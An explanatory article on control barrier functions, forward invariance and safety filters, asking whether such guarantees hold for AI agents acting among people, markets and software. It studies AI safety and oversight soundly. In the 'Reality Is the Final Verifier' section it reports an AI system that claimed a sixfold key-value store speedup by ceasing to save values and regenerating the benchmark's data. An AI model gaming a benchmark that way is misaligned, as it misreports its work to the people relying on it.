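# Forward invariance guarantees and unmodeled dynamics in open social and software systems

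## What a forward invariance guarantee says

A forward invariance guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system which starts in a safe set of states never leaves that set. The idea comes from the theory of differential equations. Control engineers now use it for machines that must stay within limits, such as a car keeping its distance from the car ahead or a walking robot landing on stepping stones. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine. For a car's brakes, that model is a handful of equations that engineers can compare with a real car on a test track. In 2026 several research groups proposed similar guarantees for AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that send email, move money and operate other software on a user's behalf. No one has comparable equations for the people, markets and programs around such an agent, so it matters a great deal exactly what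 the proof establishes and which assumptions it depends on.

### State, model and safe set

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the inputs, determines how its model evolves. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) deals with mobile robots. Their state lists quantities such as position, heading and velocity, and their inputs are commands such as acceleration and steering rate. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the state's rate of change from the current state and input. Engineers write this rule as $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input and $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ over time. The path the state follows from a given starting point is a *trajectory*.

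Engineers specify which states are acceptable by choosing a function $h$ that is nonnegative at those states and negative at all others. The *safe set* is all states $x$ with $h(x) \ge 0$, and $h$ measures how much room remains before the limit. The set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

Suppose an agent sends jobs to a shared online service. Let $x$ be the load on the service as a fraction of its capacity. The agent chooses the rate $u$ at which the load changes, so the model is $\dot x = u$. The service is overloaded when $x > 1$, so $h(x) = 1 - x$ measures the remaining room. The task is to find a rule for $u$ that makes the set $x \le 1$ forward invariant.

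Some sets of acceptable states cannot be made invariant by any rule. Derajić illustrates this with a robot that drives toward a wall. If it moves at 2 metres per second and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop. When the wall is 1.5 metres away, a crash is already certain, although the robot has not touched anything yet. A usable safe set has to leave out such states. The largest set from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever is the *viability kernel*. The load example avoids this problem because the agent in the model can drop its rate to zero at once.

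### Nagumo's condition

Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at Osaka, worked out in 1942 when a set is forward invariant. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put his German paper into English; an invariant set appears there under the older name "majorant to the right". The idea is geometric. A trajectory is a continuous path, so it can leave a closed set only by crossing the boundary, and only the velocity at boundary points matters. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) puts the condition in plain terms: the velocity must point into the set or along its edge. For a safe set written with $h$, this becomes

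$$\dot h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every } x \text{ with } h(x) = 0.$$

Nobody has to solve the equations of motion to apply it. A check along the boundary is enough for the whole future.

The theorem requires each starting state to have only one trajectory, an assumption that *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes in its statement of the result. For example, if $\dot x = 2\sqrt{|x|}$ and the set is $x \le 0$, the velocity at the boundary point $x = 0$ is zero, so the boundary test passes. But a trajectory starting there can either stay at zero forever or follow $x = t^2$ and leave the set immediately. Nagumo proved separate theorems for one solution staying in the set and for every solution staying. His boundary condition alone guarantees that at least one solution stays, but he needed an extra bound on how quickly $f$ changes near the set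 to conclude that every solution does.

The function $h$ also must not be flat at the boundary, as the overview *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) points out. Suppose someone described the load limit with $h = (1-x)^3$ instead of $1 - x$. The safe set would be the same, but $\dot h = -3(1-x)^2\,\dot x$ would be zero at $x = 1$ however fast the load was rising, so a service about to overflow would pass the boundary test. An engineer can check both requirements from the model alone.

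### The barrier condition

A rule that applies only on the boundary is a poor guide for a controller because, as Derajić notes, it lets the system reach the boundary at full speed. The barrier methods of the 2000s instead required $\dot h \ge 0$ across the whole safe set. This keeps the system safe, but the remaining room can then never shrink, so the agent in the load example could never add a job, even to an idle service.

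Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the condition that is now standard:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Most often $\alpha(h)$ is a positive constant times $h$, and $\alpha$ then stands for the constant, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). If the constant is 0.5 per minute, the room may shrink by at most half its present size per minute. A system with plenty of room can move fast, but the limit tightens as the room runs out and reaches zero on the boundary. A function $h$ that meets this condition is a *barrier function*.

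The proof of invariance takes one line. On the boundary $h = 0$ and $\alpha(0) = 0$, so the barrier condition turns into Nagumo's. In the linear case a direct calculation gives more. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate along a trajectory:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \ge 0.$$

The product never decreases, which means $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If there is room at the start, there is room at every later time, though there may be very little. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, builds on a comparison argument of this type. Because the argument holds over the whole set, it doesn't require that $h$ not be flat at the boundary. The cubed $h$ above shows why this can work. If the load rises at a steady rate, the linear barrier condition fails before $x$ reaches 1, so the engineer gets a warning that the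 boundary test did not give.

The barrier condition is also necessary for forward invariance, at least when the safe set is closed and bounded. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues proves that if such a set is forward invariant, then its $h$ satisfies the condition for some choice of $\alpha$.

### Control inputs and the safety filter

Most systems of interest have someone or something at the controls. The usual model is $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what happens when nobody acts and $g$ describes the effect of the input. The rate of change of $h$ now depends on $u$, since $\dot h = \nabla h(x)\cdot(f(x) + g(x)u)$, with $\nabla h$ the list of slopes of $h$ along each component of the state. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if at every state at least one allowed input achieves $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$. The word "allowed" matters here, because real brakes have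 a maximum force. Any controller that always picks such an input, and whose choice does not jump about when the state changes slightly, keeps the system in the safe set. (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extend the result to small disturbances.)

Engineers rarely want to design that controller from scratch. They already have one that does the job and want to stop it from doing harm. A *safety filter* sits between the existing controller and the system, takes the proposed input $u_{\text{nom}}$, and returns the nearest input that meets the barrier condition:

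$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot(f(x) + g(x)u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

A proposal that already meets the condition passes through unchanged. Since the constraint is linear in $u$, the problem is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention controllers of this general form that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

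In the load example $\dot h = -u$, so the barrier condition is

$$u \le \alpha(1 - x),$$

and the filter simply returns the smaller of the proposed rate and $\alpha(1-x)$. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per minute and let the service start at 60% load. The cap is then 0.2 per minute. A proposal to add load at 0.1 per minute goes through, while a proposal of 0.5 comes out as 0.2. Now suppose the agent always proposes more than the cap. The load follows $\dot x = \alpha(1-x)$, whose solution is $x(t) = 1 - 0.4\,e^{-0.5t}$. After two minutes the service is at 85%, after ten minutes at 99.7%, and it never reaches 100%. For any other sequence of proposals the calculation from the barrier condition gives $1 - x(t) \ge (1 - x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so in the model $x$ never passes 1.

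This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the agent, so the bound is the same whether the agent plans carefully, is confused, or is trying to cause an overload. That is a large part of the appeal for AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can yet verify.

In practice, at some states there may be no allowed input that satisfies the constraint, and the optimization then has no solution. Derajić uses a common remedy, letting the filter violate the barrier condition at a heavy penalty so that it always returns an input. The guarantee then holds only while the violation is zero.

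### Inductive invariants

Software moves in steps, so there is no velocity to check. Instead, every permitted step from a state in the set must land in the set. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (Chai and Sanfelice, 2020) imposes this condition on the jumps of systems that both flow and jump, and a Nagumo-style condition on the flow. Computer scientists call a property an *inductive invariant* if it is true at the start and every permitted step preserves it. By induction, it then holds after any number of steps. Ames and colleagues, in the 2019 overview, trace this notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Safety there means that bad things do not happen, so a program that does nothing can be safe. Lamport's work pairs it with liveness, which means that good things eventually happen.

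Suppose the service has 100 slots and a scheduler that starts empty and has three operations: reserve a slot if running and reserved jobs total fewer than 100, start a reserved job, and finish a running job. "At most 100 jobs are running" is always true of this program, but it is not inductive. From a state with 100 running jobs and one reservation, starting the reserved job would make 101. The program never reaches that state, but the property does not exclude it. The stronger property "running plus reserved jobs total at most 100" is inductive, because reserving adds one only when the total is below 100, starting a job leaves the total unchanged, and finishing one lowers it. Programmers who verify software spend a lot of their effort finding stronger properties like this one, much as a roboticist has to find the braking distance.

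The step-by-step view also changes the load example. Suppose the filter reads the load only every $\Delta$ minutes and holds the permitted rate in between. Then $x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta u_k$, and the cap $u_k \le \alpha(1 - x_k)$ gives

$$1 - x_{k+1} \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta)(1 - x_k).$$

This keeps the load within capacity if and only if $\alpha\Delta \le 1$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per minute and a reading every three minutes, a service at 60% of capacity may receive load at 0.2 per minute for three minutes, which takes it to 120%. The agent and the formula are the same as before, but the old proof does not carry over because the model of time has changed.

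### The form of a certificate

A *certificate* is a barrier function or an inductive invariant, together with the proof that it works for a stated model. Recent work offers certificates, or something close to them, for AI agents that act through software and conversation. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes barrier filters that override a language model's commands before they reach a machine. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a finite probabilistic model of an agent's tool calls from logs and uses it to calculate an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's internal activations as it writes, and states that it has no worst-case guarantee. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), "certified"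 means either that a monitor enforces a policy, assuming its fixed yes-or-no tests are correct, or that a bound on risk holds under explicit probabilistic assumptions.

The qualification in that last definition also applies to robots and cars. Every proof above shows that if the world follows the model, then the state stays in the set. For the shared service, the proof assumes that the load starts at or below capacity, that the filter reads $x$ correctly and acts without delay, and that $\dot x = u$, meaning that nothing except the agent changes the load. The bound on $x$ follows from these assumptions, but the proof does not establish that $\dot x = u$ is true of the real service.

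## The argument that open systems defeat the guarantee

Suppose another customer uses the same online service and adds load at 0.1 of capacity per minute. The real load then follows $\dot x = u + 0.1$, while the agent's safety filter still uses $\dot x = u$. If the agent adds load as fast as the filter allows, a service that starts at 60% of capacity passes 100% after about 2.2 minutes. The proof is correct, and the filter computes the right cap for its model. An *open system* is one that people, programs or events outside its model can affect, and engineers call the behavior the model leaves out *unmodeled dynamics*. Several writers on software and AI safety think that an agent working among people and markets will always face such behavior, and that guarantees about its effects on the world therefore fail.

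### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate is a theorem about the trajectories of a model.
2. The theorem carries over to the real system only if the model allows everything the real system can do that bears on $h$.
3. For an agent that acts through people, markets and other software, no useful model allows that much.
4. So the guarantee does not carry over to such an agent.

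Premise 1 restates what a certificate is. To make premise 2 exact, let $F(x,u)$ be the set of all rates of change that the model allows in state $x$ under input $u$. The simple load model allows only one, $u$ itself. A designer who wants to cover more possibilities requires the barrier condition for all of them:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } v \in F(x,u).$$

If the real rate of change always belongs to $F(x,u)$, the real trajectory meets the barrier condition and the invariance proof applies to it. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behavior of the real system and possibly more. Errors in the safe direction do no harm. For example, a customer who removes load also breaks the equation $\dot x = u$, but leaves the service with more room than the model predicts.

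Premise 3 would be false without the word "useful". A model in which the other customers can add load at any rate allows everything the real customers might do, but under that model no choice of $u$ meets the barrier condition, so the agent can never act. The premise therefore means that any model broad enough to be correct is too broad to let the agent work. Most of the disagreement is about whether this is true, which depends on the particular service or market.

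### False, unknown or vacuous

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it and often run them together.

The boldest conclusion is that the guarantee is false, so the real system will at some point leave the safe set. The premises do not support this. The theorem still holds for its model, and the real service may stay below capacity anyway, for example because other customers happen to make few requests. To show that the claim about the real service is false, someone has to identify an outside influence that occurs and is large enough to push the service over capacity.

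A more modest conclusion is that nobody can know whether the guarantee holds. That depends largely on what counts as knowing. If knowing requires a mathematical proof, then nobody knows that a car's brakes will work either. If good evidence is enough, the answer depends on the evidence for the model in question, which is much better for models of brakes than for models of customers.

The remaining conclusion is that the guarantee holds only when it is vacuous, meaning that it covers no useful state or permits no useful action. This would be the most damaging result, because more careful modeling could not repair it, but it also needs the most support. Someone would have to show that, for a particular system, every model is either too narrow or too broad. In the load example, a workable model may well exist. It does if the other customers can raise the load by at most 0.1 per minute and the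 agent can always withdraw its own jobs at least that fast.

### The dispute over program verification

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The people who met to assess the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the program did what its designers' model required and that model did not include the moon.

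Smith's explanation is the source of premises 1 and 2. To prove a program correct, a programmer writes a specification of what it should do and shows that the program satisfies it. Both are formal descriptions in terms of the same model, so the proof establishes only that they agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but he saw no theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because programmers build the simulator from a model too.

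De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had earlier criticized program proofs for a different reason. They argued that people trust mathematical proofs because mathematicians read and test them, while nobody wants to read long, tedious proofs about programs. Software that checks proofs mechanically largely removes this doubt about whether a proof is correct, but Smith's problem remains even when it is.

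The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping claim, that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that deduction can settle facts about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causes at work in physical machines. The article drew angry letters, and Barwise (1989) reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier and two co-authors replied to Fetzer that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. If such differences ruled out useful models, they added, physical science would be impossible.

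The logician Barwise thought that people on the verification side often mistook a model for the thing it models, an error he named the "Fallacy of Identification". He argued that once they avoid it, a theorem about a program is like any other piece of applied mathematics, as trustworthy as the evidence for its model. He rated models of computers above average because people build computers and know how they work.

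Experience since then mostly favors Barwise over Fetzer. Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and timing. Researchers who looked for faults in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, found them in its unverified parts.

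But this defense of verification depends on good models, so it is much less reassuring for a designer whose agent deals with customers and traders. Boolean functions describe logic gates well because chip makers carefully build the gates to behave that way, and no similar process makes customers' behavior fit an equation.

### Why reasoning inside a model cannot certify it

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, apply Smith's point to software written by AI agents. They distinguish the *requirement gap*, between the written requirements and what people want, from the *model gap*, between the assumed environment and the real one. In one of their cases, an AI system asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request, reported about six times the original throughput. It had stopped saving the values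 and was regenerating the benchmark's predictable ones from a stored seed. The requirements did not include a rule that the store must keep whatever a client supplies, and the benchmark was based on the wrong assumption that predictable values represent real use.

Either mismatch can undermine a forward invariance certificate. If $h$ leaves out something people care about, the filter protects the wrong set, however accurate the equations are. Nancy Leveson, who studies software accidents, believes this is the more common failure. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

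Certifying that the model gap is closed requires showing that the model includes every real condition that could affect the outcome. No deduction from the model can establish this, because it is a claim about what the model leaves out. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger one, and even a complete formal description of the world would itself be a model. Real-world testing supplies new information, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that nobody can stage every outage or security breach, and that some relevant conditions don't exist yet. Their examples include a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces its memory. Releasing a program may also change how people behave.

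The part about enlarging the model applies to bridges as much as to markets. It shows that nobody can prove a model complete from the inside, but not that any particular model is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues note that a program accepted under a faulty model may never misbehave, because the condition that would expose the fault may never arise, and that evidence can narrow the gap between the model and the system. The part about change is what applies specifically to open systems. Measurements of a bridge's steel stay relevant for decades, whereas data on how heavily customers use a service may be out of date the week a competitor closes.

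They make an exception for explicitly bounded cases, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. An engineer can write down every pair of inputs and the circuit's Boolean rules, so the model can be complete for the property that the output is the sum modulo 256. Timing, power use and temperature would each need a further model with its own possible omissions. The scheduler with 100 slots is close to this case as long as jobs can start only through its three operations. A system can therefore be closed with respect to one property and open with respect to another, so anyone applying premise 3 has to say which property the certificate covers.

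### Why social settings are harder to model

Smith already thought that some subjects are harder to model than others. He borrowed Terry Winograd's term "systematic domains" for areas where people can list the relevant objects and relationships in advance, such as warehouse inventories or flight paths near an airport. He contrasted these with negotiation, teaching and anything else that depends on what people intend. He observed that a telephone company can model its lines and even the statistics of calls, but not what the callers say.

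In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give a definition of openness that fits AI agents. A task is open to the extent that the conditions for a valid action remain unsettled until the agent has started work. For example, an instruction to notify a customer might mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it isn't evidence for premise 3, but it does show that an agent's designer may lack the function $h$ as well as a model of the dynamics.

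Dickson (2024) makes the most direct case for premise 3 in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The first of his three limitations concerning models is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so for the physical world they can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation over a short time. His example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely on Mars. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

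The second limitation he gives is that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, scientists would have to simulate a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated one minimal cell, made of 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The third limitation is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. A multi-year project at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

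The biological examples are weaker than they look. A commenter on the post objected that the researchers Dickson criticizes had asked a narrower question, such as whether a synthesis machine can produce certain known pathogens. Answering that requires a model of the machine and a list of the pathogens, but not a simulated patient. How much the limitation on starting data matters also depends on the safe set. For the online service, the designer has to measure only one number, the load.

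Dickson's chatbot example is much harder to narrow in this way. Whether an answer contributes to misinformation depends on what the reader does with it, such as posting it online, putting it in a political speech or emailing it to a stranger. A modeler can't say in advance whose minds the model would have to include. The boundary of the safe set is also unclear, because even genuine photographs can mislead people when someone shows them out of context. It's hard to think of a short list that would narrow the problem for misinformation as a list of pathogens does for a DNA synthesizer.

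### What the advocates claim

The proposal that Dickson mainly criticizes, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), is more cautious than his summary of it. The paper covers a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In a barrier certificate, these components are the equations of motion, the function $h$ and the invariance proof.

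Under their definition, the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few. So the advocates accept premise 2. They also concede part of premise 3. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to understand, and they expect models of social phenomena to be weaker than models of machines. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and having the verifier check the specification against every combination. Dickson says that advocates hope for a failure rate of effectively 0%, but their definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm.

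Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include the model's uncertainty in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. It falls to zero as $n$ grows, which is a problem for forward invariance because that guarantee has no time limit. The method also requires a value for $\epsilon$, and finding one for a market may be as hard as modeling the market.

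Another answer is that an AI system could reliably carry out a dangerous plan only in a world predictable enough to model. This is somewhat persuasive for scenarios in which an AI system deliberately takes control, but much less so for accidents, because an agent can overload a service without predicting anything. Even a deliberate plan needs a forecast along only one path, whereas a certificate must cover every path the system might take.

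They also reply that the objection applies to every approach to safety, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is true and a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't show that a particular guarantee carries over to the real system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the scheme moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats they are worried about.

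ARIA, the British research funding agency where David Dalrymple works, takes a bolder position. Its *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) includes the belief that people will eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing." (Social affordances are, roughly, the possibilities for action that a social setting offers.) This belief contradicts premise 3, but it is a reason for funding research, and because it concerns what people will eventually build, it doesn't refute the premise for any agent in use now.

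### Which premise each reply attacks

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has replied to worries about complexity that a world model must be sound but need not be complete. This defeats the form of premise 2 that Dickson relies on, which requires the modeler to describe the world precisely. The version above requires only that the model allow what the world does. Against that version, a defender of soundness still has to show that such a permissive model leaves the agent something useful to do, which is a dispute about premise 3.

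Other replies address premise 3 directly. A designer can assume a bound on outside influences and leave enough safety margin to absorb them, which works if there is good reason to believe the bound. If outsiders may be hostile, the designer can plan for every action available to them, provided someone can list those actions. A system can also learn the missing dynamics from data as it runs, assuming that past behavior is a guide to future behavior.

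An engineer can also change the system instead of the model by confining the agent to a small set of operations that someone can describe completely, as in Steve Omohundro's proposal for gatekeepers that check each action. This makes the agent more like the 8-bit adder. Smith warned about the drawback in 1985, when designers were avoiding the problem of human operators by specifying only a machine's internal actions. They could then prove that the machine would raise the voltage on a line, but not that it would launch a missile only if the attack was real.

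Run-time checks do not change any of the premises. They compare the model's assumptions with what is happening and raise an alarm when the two diverge, which replaces some of the advance guarantee with a warning. In the load example, the filter would detect that the load is rising faster than the agent's own rate. The warning helps only if it comes while the agent can still keep the service below capacity.

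## Unknown parameters and missing state variables

The model $\dot x = u$ of the online service can have a wrong parameter or lack a state variable. If each unit of load that the agent requests really adds five units, a parameter is wrong, and designers can often handle this by allowing for a range of values. If other programs are holding requests that they will send again in a few seconds, the model lacks a state variable that tracks those requests. This is harder to handle because the current load alone no longer determines future load.

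*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. *Parameter uncertainty* means that the equations have the right form but contain unknown constants. *Structural uncertainty* means that the form is wrong. Its examples include a missing state variable and omitted delays. More data narrows down an unknown constant if the true system belongs to the family of models the designer is fitting. Otherwise, more data only identifies the best model in the wrong family. Both kinds of uncertainty tend to dominate over long horizons, which a forward invariance guarantee has to cover.

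### A wrong number in the right equation

Suppose other programs that use the same service copy what the agent does. Each job the agent sends leads to four more, so $\dot x = Gu$ with a gain $G$ of 5. The filter still caps $u$ at $\alpha(1-x)$. If the agent always asks for more than the cap, the remaining room is $(1-x(0))\,e^{-G\alpha t}$. This stays positive for any positive $G$, so the load never exceeds capacity, even though it rises five times as fast as the designer expected.

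A wrong gain does cause problems in other setups. If the filter reads the load only every $\Delta$ minutes, the earlier condition $\alpha\Delta \le 1$ becomes $G\alpha\Delta \le 1$, so a design that was safe at a gain of 1 can overshoot at a gain of 5. If the load also rises by itself and the agent has to withdraw jobs to compensate, the withdrawals are too weak when the gain is below 1.

Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, deal with an unknown gain in continuous time. They assume that the real input lies between $a$ and $b$ times the command, where $0 < a \le 1 \le b$, and choose a command that meets the barrier condition for every gain in that range. The gain may change over time, but the real input must not depend on past commands. For gains between 1 and 5, their filter would cut the cap on added load to $\alpha(1-x)/5$.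 If the real gain is 1, the agent then fills the service a fifth as fast as it safely could.

### An equation with a variable missing

Other clients rarely react at once. Let $y$ be the true rate at which the load changes, and suppose it follows the agent's command with a lag $\varepsilon$:

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \varepsilon\,\dot y = -y + Gu.$$

When the agent holds $u$ steady, $y$ moves toward $Gu$, and the gap shrinks by about 63% every $\varepsilon$ minutes. A designer who writes $\dot x = u$ has left out $y$, so $y$ is a missing state variable.

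Let $G = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ minutes and $\alpha = 1$ per minute, and compare two moments when the service is at 90% of capacity. At the first, the load is momentarily steady, so $y = 0$, and it then rises toward 100% without passing it. At the second, the load is still rising at 1 per minute because of an earlier burst, and it peaks at about 108%. Even if the agent immediately set its command to zero at the second moment, the load would rise by $\varepsilon y = 0.2$ from 90% as the rate died away. Yet the filter computes the same cap of 0.1 per minute at both moments, because both have $x = 0.9$. Any other condition on $x$ alone would also give the same result for both, so it can't determine which is safe.

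A badly measured variable is a much milder problem than a missing one. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) studies filters that use a state estimate with bounded error. It adds a term to the barrier condition and proves that the original safe set stays invariant when the error is small, and that a somewhat larger set does when the error is bigger. In the load example, the guarantee also weakens gradually, even without the extra term. If the filter always reads the load 5 points too low, the load settles at 105% at worst. When $y$ is missing, the overshoot depends on an unmeasured quantity.

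*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports the effect on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter got its state from a model trained on camera images. With ordinary color images, it failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images added, it succeeded every time. These filters had no proof of invariance, so the experiment is evidence about missing variables more than about certificates.

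The color images contained some information about temperature, since melted wax looks different. A simple classifier trained on them sorted states into safe and unsafe with 87% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was only 63%, so the overall accuracy hid most of the gap. Kim and colleagues also made a robot with only a color camera safer by using infrared images during training, although the robot became more cautious. This remedy requires already suspecting that temperature matters.

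Ordinary testing can also hide a missing variable. According to *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), when a model makes no allowance for its own systematic error, that error distorts the fitted constants. Suppose the real service has $G = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and an engineer fits $\dot x = Gu$ to tests that each start from rest with a constant command. A six-second test gives a gain of about 1.07, because the other clients have hardly begun to react. Repeating that test a thousand times only makes the estimate of 1.07 more precise. A two-minute test gives 4.5, and the disagreement between the two gains is a clue that the equation is wrong. The paper recommends adding an error term when the differences between data and predictions follow a smooth pattern, but an engineer who ran only short tests would not see this pattern.

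### Lag and amplification together

In the load example a gain of 5 is harmless without a lag, and at $\alpha = 1$ a lag of 0.2 minutes is harmless with a gain of 1 if the service starts at rest. The combination is not harmless. Let $r = 1 - x$ be the remaining room, and suppose the agent always asks for more than the cap, so that $u = \alpha r$. Since $\dot r = -y$, the two equations combine into

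$$\varepsilon\,\ddot r + \dot r + G\alpha\, r = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Trying $r = e^{st}$ gives $\varepsilon s^2 + s + G\alpha = 0$, with the solutions

$$s = \frac{-1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4G\alpha\varepsilon}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Let the service start empty and at rest, so $r = 1$ and $\dot r = 0$. If $4G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$, both solutions are real and negative, and $r$ falls toward zero without reaching it. If $4G\alpha\varepsilon > 1$, the solutions are complex and $r$ oscillates as it shrinks, which takes it below zero. The load therefore stays below capacity exactly when

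$$4G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1.$$

Otherwise the first overshoot is $e^{-\pi/\sqrt{4G\alpha\varepsilon - 1}}$ of capacity.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the left side, $4\alpha G\varepsilon$, is 0.8 at a gain of $G = 1$, and the design is safe. At a gain of 5 it is 4.0, and the load passes capacity after about 29 seconds and peaks at 116%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.25 brings the left side down to exactly 1 and restores safety. The designer only needs an upper bound on $G\varepsilon$ to choose a safe $\alpha$, because any $\alpha$ up to $1/(4G\varepsilon)$ works. A lower $\alpha$ also slows the agent. If the real gain is 1, the agent needs about nine minutes to fill the service to 90% at $\alpha = 0.25$, compared with two minutes at $\alpha = 1$.

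The phrase "at rest" matters. For a general start the load stays below capacity exactly when $x \le 1$, $4G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$ and

$$y \le k(1-x), \qquad k = \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4G\alpha\varepsilon}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For a gain of 1 and $\alpha = 1$, $k$ is about 3.6, so at 90% load the service can absorb a rate of at most 0.36 per minute. That is why the start with $y = 1$ failed. The set $x \le 1$ alone is not invariant for any positive lag, so a forward invariance guarantee for the real service has to describe a set of pairs $(x, y)$.

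### Bounding the hidden dynamics by their energy

This calculation relied on the hidden dynamics being a single lag. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, need to know less. They write the real input as $u + w$, where $w$ is whatever the unmodeled dynamics add to the command. For a delay of $\tau$ seconds, $w(t) = u(t-\tau) - u(t)$. They put no limit on $w$ at any particular moment. They assume an *integral quadratic constraint*, which limits its accumulated energy:

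$$\int_0^T e^{\alpha t}\left(z(t)^2 - w(t)^2\right)dt \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

Here $z$ is the output of a known filter $F$ that receives the same commands. The designer chooses $F$ large enough to cover every delay or lag that seems possible. The weight $e^{\alpha t}$ counts late deviations more heavily, so hidden dynamics that decay slowly require a larger $F$.

The barrier condition then becomes

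$$\dot h - \lambda\,(z^2 - w^2) \ge -\alpha h \quad \text{for every } w,$$

with a positive constant $\lambda$ that the designer picks. The proof follows the earlier calculation, except that the derivative of $e^{\alpha t}h$ is now at least $\lambda e^{\alpha t}(z^2 - w^2)$ instead of zero. Integrating from 0 to $T$ and applying the constraint gives the same bound on $h$ as before. The product $e^{\alpha t}h$ may dip along the way, but never below its starting value.

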